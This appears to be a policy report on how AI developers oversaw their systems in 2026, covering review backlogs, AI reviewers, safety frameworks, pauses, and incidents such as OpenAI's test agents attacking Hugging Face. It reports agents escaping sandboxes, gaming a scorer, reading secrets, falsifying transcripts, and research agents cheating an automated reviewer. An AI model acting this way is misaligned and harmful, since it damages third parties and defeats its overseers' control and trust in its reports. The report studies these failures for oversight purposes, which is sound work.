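Suppose Northmere, the invented developer from earlier, and a rival would both like eight more weeks to test their next models. If both take the time, neither gains on the other. If only Northmere takes it, the rival launches first and signs up Northmere's customers. So both launch without the extra testing, although each would have preferred that both wait.

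Anthropic makes this argument about itself, saying that one developer could pause immediately but this would mostly change who was in front. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way everyone could verify. Verification is difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

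Financial commitments add to the pressure to build. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of this commits the company for years ahead. To pay bills of that size, a developer has to keep selling, and new models are a large part of what it sells.

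A developer that wants to keep going has an interest in believing that stopping would achieve nothing. That argument is also weaker for a developer with a large lead. If Northmere spends eight weeks on testing, it might lose first place to a rival six weeks behind, but probably not to one a year behind. Competition can explain why a developer is reluctant to wait, but not why it fails to hire more reviewers or give a tester a direct line to the board, since it can do both without delaying a launch.

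### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers, or "clocks", for each new model generation. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review specified in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained. They chose "check" over "understand" because a specified review can be finished, while understanding may never be complete.

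In this invented schedule, a developer starts training each model as soon as the previous one is ready, and a single team reviews them in turn:

| Model | Time to build | Ready in month | Time to check | Review ends in month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 8 | 2 months | 10 |
| Second | 5 months | 13 | 3 months | 16 |
| Third | 3 months | 16 | 4 months | 20 |
| Fourth | 3 months | 19 | | |

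The developer finishes its fourth model a month before anyone has finished checking the third. If the third has a flaw, the fourth may well have inherited it. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for the backlog that builds up when a developer trains or releases a new generation before people have adequately assessed the important uncertainties and incidents from the last one. If the building and checking times had both been public, an outsider could have seen the trend by the second model, when building took three months less than before and checking took a month more.

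They do not claim that trouble begins when the two numbers meet, because a review's length does not determine its quality and a review need not take less time than training. They therefore want each developer to also publish a rule stating in advance what must be complete before the next major step. This rule would determine when the pressure on reviewers, as shown by the two numbers, requires a pause.

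A developer could manipulate both numbers, by starting the building clock late or by asking for a thinner review to shorten the checking time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an independent supervisor keep the clocks and raw logs, and that building time be recorded in stages. Until such a supervisor exists, developers would have to time themselves, which makes the first published figures less trustworthy. Rosenbacke and colleagues also say that publishing the figures would reveal information about governance but not about capabilities. That seems slightly optimistic, since a rival would probably want to know how long a training run took.

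The clocks would also miss some delays, because they measure whole generations of models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026 but understood its significance only in July. Neither clock would show a lag like that, so Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest also recording the time from a warning sign to an adequate assessment of it.

### Can AI supply the missing reviewers?

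If a developer can copy AI workers, it can presumably copy AI reviewers too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, because engineers had missed all of those bugs, but about two-thirds would still have got through.

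Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, went further and tested whether agents could fix a model's bad behaviour as well as find it. Two of the three have ties to Anthropic. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, invented facts, privacy violations and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and saw the score. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen.

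For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The price difference matters more for the reviewer shortage. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher.

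In a smaller experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, for about 60 hours and raised its score to 65 per cent on an audit of the same ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The result is encouraging because people may eventually need models they trust to help check more capable ones. But it covers only the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues caution that it does not directly apply to overall alignment.

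All of this depends on having a good test for the failure. Where one exists, AI labour closes much of the gap, because nobody has to read 150 attempts to see which scored best. But someone still has to check whether the agents were honest. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In a few, it described a banned plan misleadingly to get it past an automated reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cheating, and nobody knows how many cases it missed.

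Using the same model to build and to check weakens the checking because copies tend to share blind spots. If each reviewer misses one flaw in five, three reviewers whose mistakes are independent would all miss a given flaw 0.8 per cent of the time. Three copies with identical blind spots would all miss it 20 per cent of the time, so the second and third copies add nothing. Models from different developers should do better than copies, but they may still share training data and methods.

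Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think AI-made safety research will contain errors that people find unusually hard to spot, even if no agent intends harm. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be ones that humans overlook. Some will also be errors that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. They acknowledge that human research has plenty of errors too. In most fields later work corrects them, but with a dangerous model the correction might come only after its release.

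In the invented example with 16,000 actions a day, AI reviewers could read every action and flag one in twenty. The 20 human reviewers could then read all 800 flagged actions and clear the queue. The remaining risk would lie in the 15,200 actions that the AI reviewers had passed. To estimate it, the developer could plant 100 known flaws among the actions and count how many the AI reviewers found. Checking the AI reviewers this way takes far less work than reading every action. But people can only plant flaws they have thought of. Chen and colleagues describe the same limit for their own agents, which have nothing to work on when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test.

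## How well did developers oversee their own systems in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both investigated the incidents their AI systems caused in 2026 and told the public about them. They were much slower to notice the incidents, and Anthropic found its own only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI staff had seen agents misbehaving about six weeks before the attack began, and two weeks before the attack they decided to let a test run continue.

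### The attack on Hugging Face

The main sources for this case are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. The attack grew out of a routine test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, because it wanted to measure its models' full capabilities. It relied instead on sealed environments that were supposed to cut each agent off from the other agents and from most of the internet.

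METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, and used only for internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, had a smaller part.

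The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI gives these dates:

- **12 May:** An agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, the first post on a message board.
- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.
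- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** The agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
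- **7 July:** Cybersecurity tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the ExploitGym runs.
- **20 July:** OpenAI recognised that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face and began containment.
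- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI therefore recognised its role nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after its staff first noticed the message board, and it needed some help from Hugging Face, the victim. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data were affected. Three days later, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, which is the strongest evidence for OpenAI's role that did not come from OpenAI.

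### Warnings that did not reach the right people

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as an account of signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Before the attack, a team saw the message board in May and the on-call responders saw one in June. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered.

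The decision of 27 June is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight. Agents have to hack in ExploitGym, so responders should more or less expect hacking alerts during a run, and stopping the test at every one would mean never finishing it. But the responders had also learned that agents meant to be isolated were communicating. That communication was not part of the test, and it meant that the isolation OpenAI was relying on had already failed.

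OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then it knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. It had blocked the route they used and removed a shared credential, but it kept the service, and the agents found another way out within about a day. OpenAI seems to have treated the compromise only as a software fault, though it was also evidence of what the agents would try.

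Once OpenAI decided to act, it shut the models down fairly quickly but not completely. The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began shutting down the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. By 23 July staff reported having shut down all work involving the family of experimental models, but on 29 July they found another version still in use and shut that down too. OpenAI is now building tools that let responders halt every test of a given type at once, which suggests that they had no reliable way to do this in July.

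OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning as it works, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In July, such monitoring mostly covered coding agents. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans at length. But OpenAI made it after the event, when it knew what to look for, and an earlier alert would have helped only if the responders had decided differently from their colleagues on 27 June. OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more. The company now expects teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

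### What METR could and could not check

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. According to METR, the agreed period began on 26 June, although nearly all the records it read date from 7 July or later.

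The subjects OpenAI left out matter more than the dates. METR did not examine the incidents in May, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the company's investigation or its planned fixes. Its report is good evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether OpenAI's staff handled the warnings well. The account of who knew what in May, June and July comes only from OpenAI. The company is unlikely to have invented an account that makes it look bad, but it may have left out things that look worse.

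LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. One wrote that no other industry would call the work independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite METR back. But METR took no payment, although it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and it says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions other than what the report notes. After the team pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI also let it return twice. Still, METR admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its judgments about drafting and redaction.

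Another difficulty was that METR had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work, so it gave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. In a passage the LessWrong commenters quote, one of these agents summarised a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. A second AI reviewer flagged the first as possibly too harsh. METR saw no sign that either was misleading it on purpose. But the commenters point out that METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. This is a real example of the shared blind spots described in the previous section.

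The agents' transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and some worked out how to falsify them. METR found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. An investigator who relies on such records needs a second source that the agents cannot edit.

### A misaligned model or a careless company?

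On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, devoted to this incident. Its summary describes the attack as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of how people could lose control of AI. The brief draws on the two companies' disclosures and METR's report, so it interprets the facts but does not independently confirm them.

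In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It is more concerned that current training methods can produce misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. More capable agents might understand the safeguards and plan around them, so OpenAI's success in stopping these agents does not guarantee that anyone could stop their successors. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon it could happen.

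*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and calls for more attention to ordinary corporate liability. This is a little unfair to the panel. Its brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, all of which are the company's responsibility. But the panel gives the model's goals more weight than the company's decisions.

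Tucker and colleagues' emphasis is more useful than the panel's for judging governance capacity. Nobody knew in June how to train an equally capable model that would reliably refuse to cheat, but the on-call staff could have stopped the run that month, and managers could have kept the tests switched off in July. Either decision might have prevented the attack. The panel's concern matters more over a longer period, because even a company with excellent procedures would struggle against agents that could hide what they were doing.

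### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, nine days before the company's responders let the ExploitGym run continue. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The company acknowledged the episode to a parliamentary hearing in October.

For the first 44 to 74 of the 84 days, OpenAI did not know what had happened. It then knew for another 10 to 40 days without telling the government. A company needs some time to confirm what happened, and a premature warning can cause confusion. But OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it recognised the connection, so it can move faster. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, while shortening the second depends on somebody having the duty to call the victim.

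The late notice also limited what Australia could do. A government that learns of an intrusion within a day can change passwords, preserve its logs and check whether anyone else used the same weakness, but after 12 weeks some of those logs may no longer exist.

### Anthropic's search of its records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

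Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts are very hard to find by sampling. If each had been in a single transcript, a reviewer who read a random 5 per cent would have had about a 14 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³) of reading any of the three, so Anthropic was right to search the whole collection. The fourth incident shows that the first count was too low, either because the search missed something or because it did not cover every relevant record.

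The search also reflects badly on Anthropic's earlier oversight. The company had held the evidence since April and needed no new data to find it, but did not look until it had a reason to. *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, credits the OpenAI incident with prompting disclosures from two other laboratories. If Hugging Face had not noticed its intruders, Anthropic might have left those transcripts unread for much longer.

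### When a contractor runs the tests

Meta and Google also had incidents, in both cases during tests run by Irregular, a contractor that specialises in AI security. Outside specialists may be better at designing difficult tests, and they have less at stake in a launch than the team that built the model. But outsourcing also divides oversight between two organisations, which can leave gaps.

Suppose Northmere, the invented developer from earlier, hires a contractor to test a model with its safeguards removed. The contractor builds the test environment and watches the network, while Northmere knows how the model behaved in earlier tests. One night an agent contacts an address the contractor doesn't recognise. This could be part of the exercise, so the contractor emails Northmere, whose staff are asleep. The contractor can switch off its own machines, but it can't stop Northmere's other tests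 of the same model. The owner of the address sees an attack from a company it has never heard of, and the contract forbids the contractor to discuss Northmere's unreleased models with anyone else.

Each organisation in this example could do its own job properly and still leave the victim uninformed. Both also have reasons to keep quiet. The contractor wants more work from Northmere, and Northmere can tell itself that any mistake in the set-up was the contractor's. A contractor that serves several developers may also repeat one mistake for all of them, but it may be the first to see a pattern. This is valuable because, as the UN panel notes, no single organisation sees enough incidents to identify every new problem.

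A more promising remedy than bringing all testing back in-house is to decide before each test who will watch it live, who can stop every copy of the model without asking permission, and who will contact the victim if something goes wrong. A developer that hands over the testing and keeps none of these duties no longer oversees a system it is still responsible for. In-house testing alone would not solve the problem, since OpenAI ran the ExploitGym tests itself, and even the UK AI Security Institute had an incident in one of its own tests.

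### How long each step took

The delays below run from the first unauthorised access to the outside organisation's systems. A dash marks a step with no reliable date.

| Case | Detect | Challenge | Stop | Reverse | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face (11 July) | 9 days | Staff let a run continue 14 days before the attack | 8 days | Began after 9 days | Victim after 9 days, public after 10 |
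| OpenAI and Medicare (18 June) | 44 to 74 days | – | – | – | Government after 84 days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents (from April) | 82 to 120 days for the earliest | – | – | – | Public after 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | – | – | – | – | Public in September |
| Meta, test run by Irregular | – | – | – | – | – |
| Google, test run by Irregular | – | – | – | – | – |

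In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI began stopping the tests a day before it realised whom they had harmed, so "stop" comes before "detect". The range for Anthropic assumes it started searching after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July.

OpenAI's delay is much longer when measured from the first warning. Recognition came 23 days after the alert of 27 June and about 55 days after the observations in late May. A company can make its response look quick by counting from the alert it acted on, so comparisons between developers have to use the same starting point.

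The "challenge" column is nearly empty. Dates of access and disclosure usually become public, but outsiders learn that a manager overruled an objection only if somebody writes it down and the company publishes it. The "reverse" column also needs caution. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt its damaged systems, but neither could undo the copying of private code or the reading of data.

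### Did the companies cope?

Several facts in this record support a defence of the developers. All these systems were being tested, and tests are meant to expose dangerous abilities before customers get access. OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents within about a day of the July alert, told the victim immediately and published a long report that disclosed its own bad decision of 27 June. Much of the case against OpenAI is known only because OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI then paused some training and changed its rules for responding to alerts. Anthropic published its first results nine days after OpenAI's announcement. 80,000 Hours, which is very worried about AI, agrees that the incidents did not cause significant damage.

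This defence is convincing on honesty but weaker on control. OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. METR reports that the activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. OpenAI's responders did not intervene until 19 July, when they shut down a later round of activity against OpenAI's own systems. So the attack ending without great damage is little evidence that OpenAI could have contained a worse one.

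The known dates in these cases do not show any developer catching its system before it reached somebody else's computers. Some of the delay may come from bad luck and inexperience with a new kind of incident, and the companies' procedures have probably improved since July. But a developer that finds a break-in after nine days, or after three months, can no longer prevent the harm. It has to hope the harm was small, and good disclosure afterwards mostly helps the next company.

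Outside pressure may change how developers oversee their systems. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) mentions an official investigation by Alabama, though the summary is AI-generated and mixes incidents from several companies.

### Incidents that nobody has found

All of this evidence comes from incidents that somebody discovered, which are unlikely to be typical. The Hugging Face case was discovered because the victim was a technology company able to trace the intrusion, and because agents later set off an alert inside OpenAI that led its responders to the stolen credentials. A single agent that quietly read a small charity's files might never be noticed.

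The published counts cannot be used to rank the developers. Anthropic has four recorded incidents partly because it searched 141,000 transcripts, and a company that searched none would have a count of zero. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. That number must also depend partly on how hard METR looked.

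The delays in the table are probably too short for the same reason. The table includes only incidents the companies found, so a break-in from April that is still undiscovered in December does not appear, even though its delay is already eight months.

Developers could estimate how many incidents they miss by having two teams search the same records separately. Suppose the first team finds six incidents, the second finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, which suggests that it finds about half of all incidents and that there are about ten in total. Together the teams found eight, so about two remain. The estimate would be too low if some incidents were hard for both teams to see, as they might be if both used the same AI model to read the records.

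METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would ask what led the agents to misbehave and how their training contributed. A common log would also show how many records each company searched to find the incidents it reported, which outsiders currently don't know.

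## Who has the authority to stop a developer's own work?

Senior executives can stop training and releases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at OpenAI a committee of the board can also halt a release. Outside evaluators gained more access to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but no power to stop their work. Both companies paused some of their own work that year, which shows that they can use this authority, but each decided for itself when to stop and restart.

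### From threshold to decision

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to required safeguards. The developer describes a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, adds safeguards if the model has it or comes close, and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It has three tiers for cyberattacks. A tier 1 model gives roughly as much help as public sources do. A tier 2 model lets a small group automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

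Before release, OpenAI runs tests that measure a model's danger indirectly. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached the next capability tier, but a high score does not prove that it has, so the company also consults experts and outside testers. It treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later get more out of the model. OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff record why and what might change that judgement.

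The last step relies on what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Two careful people could reach opposite decisions from the same scores, so it matters a great deal who decides.

Testing before release also misses capabilities that people add afterwards. Goemans and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe in *Position* three ways to make a finished model more capable without retraining it: giving it more computing power per answer, building better tools around it, and connecting it to restricted data or equipment. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They suggest that developers estimate what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of looking for its absolute limit. Developers would still sometimes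 get this estimate wrong, so someone needs the authority to withdraw a model after release as well as to delay its release.

### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards for each powerful model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The advisers therefore cannot block a release over the chief executive's objection, but the committee can.

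A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can require safeguards, up to halting a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that regards OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a major loss for the public. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured the committee's powers during that restructuring. The Foundation is the non-profit that appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and owns a stake in it worth close to $200 billion. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the interests of shareholders.

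The committee appears to use this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Kolter has an interest in describing his committee as effective, and outsiders don't know which models it delayed or for how long. Still, testimony that delays happened is stronger evidence than a description of a procedure.

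The committee has limited information, time and independence. All its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the warnings that came before the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the board of the business, so most of the people supervising the company shared responsibility for the decisions they were supervising. The restructuring terms required the foundation to have a second director with no seat on that board by late October.

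Formal authority can also fail when people refuse to accept it. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. The board could not run the company without its staff, and Altman was back within five days.

OpenAI's two frameworks create another difficulty. The older one requires the company to have adequate safeguards during development, as well as at release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level. Not For Private Gain points out that the newer one lacks the commitment to stop development at that level and mostly covers models that customers use, yet it is the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties under California law. OpenAI fairly describes the older framework as the place for practices that go beyond legal requirements, but this means the company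 can change its most important promise to stop more easily than many of its others.

### Anthropic's trust and Google DeepMind's councils

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions under the company's safety framework and share their reasoning with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of the company's directors, up to a majority.

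The trust can influence who runs Anthropic, but not the company's day-to-day decisions. If the trustees thought a training run was dangerous, they could complain to the board or elect different directors, who could overrule or replace the chief executive, but that might take weeks. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This provision may matter more as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public, a plan that Rosenbacke and colleagues mention.

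Google DeepMind has no equivalent of the foundation or the trust. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", and tests should raise an alert before a model reaches one. Staff then write a response plan, which goes for approval to internal bodies such as the company's council on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The members of these bodies work for Google, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have voting control of its parent company, Alphabet. Google can probably act on a warning as quickly as its rivals, but if its senior executives all wanted to continue, nobody with a separate duty to the public could stop them.

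### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a promise to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set public goals for safeguards, and on regular Risk Reports about the company's models.

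Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It also argued that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told Time magazine he worried that danger might rise gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm. The new condition about competitors is also a problem. If three developers were within two months of one another, none would have a significant lead, so a policy like Anthropic's would not oblige any of them to pause, however dangerous their models were. The old pledge would have bound Anthropic in that situation.

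The old pledge offered less protection than it seemed to, though, because Anthropic could rewrite it at any time, including when it became hard to keep. Outsiders still lost a public standard for judging the company. Before February, they could have accused Anthropic of breaking its word if it continued its work, whereas now they have to argue about whether its lead is "significant".

### The pauses of 2026

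Within six months of the change, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their work voluntarily.

| What stopped | Trigger | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release (August) | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
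| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models with tools (September) | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October | Security exercises in which agents tried to escape |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The planned October release did not go ahead | Work on later models |
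| Anthropic's external cyber tests and riskier training environments (disclosed 31 August) | Followed the discovery of break-ins by Claude models during tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Lower-risk training |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Agents often run code and use tools during this stage of training, so pausing it removes much of the danger of an escape without shutting down the whole company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. The company then reviewed each piece of work separately before letting it resume, starting with safety research. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training runs and tests were still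 on hold.

By then OpenAI had also extended its automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that gives tools to its strongest models. The company estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. The new 30-minute rule for serious alerts applies to the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI does not explain in the post what happens if the research team wants to continue and the security team does not.

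OpenAI paused training on 20 September and resumed it on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found weaknesses that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and concluded that agents could not have easily exploited any route to the internet while evading its monitors.

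These findings are a good argument for the pause. They also suggest that OpenAI had restarted too early in August, because the next escape came only 23 days after it restarted its largest run. The pause was public by 25 September, but OpenAI did not disclose that it had ended until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on public information would have thought that training was still paused.

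Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any convincing answer to "who can say no?" should include a named person, a date, a number that others can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. OpenAI's pauses do well on dates and numbers, and they are clearly stops in use. But the company's August post does not name the person who ordered the pause, and no outsider observed the decision to restart. It would therefore be hard to identify who was responsible if resuming training on 1 October had been a mistake.

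The pauses were also short. OpenAI paused for two weeks and later for 11 days, and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses, on 3 September. GPT-6.2 Astra followed within months of the shelved GPT-6.1. A developer can evidently stop briefly and remain competitive, which weakens the claim that stopping unilaterally achieves nothing. The pauses don't show whether any of these companies would stop for six months while a rival caught up, which is the situation Anthropic had in mind when it dropped its pledge.

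Three of the four pauses followed incidents. In the fourth, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in internal tests. A safety framework should produce more decisions of that kind. The August pause was partly one too, because the evidence about Astra's abilities came before any known harm from that model. But OpenAI's framework contained no specific safeguards for a Critical model, so the company had to devise them while the model was in training. OpenAI has promised to revise the framework.

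### What embedded evaluators can see and do

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that developers give outside evaluators a permanent place inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

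For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. An embedded evaluator would also see which warnings reach whom within the company and what people say about them.

Anthropic has largely kept its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can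 object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic heavily redacted the evidence behind METR's October assessment, which suggests how much such a right can matter. The assessment began before the company announced these terms, so it may not be a fair test of them. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

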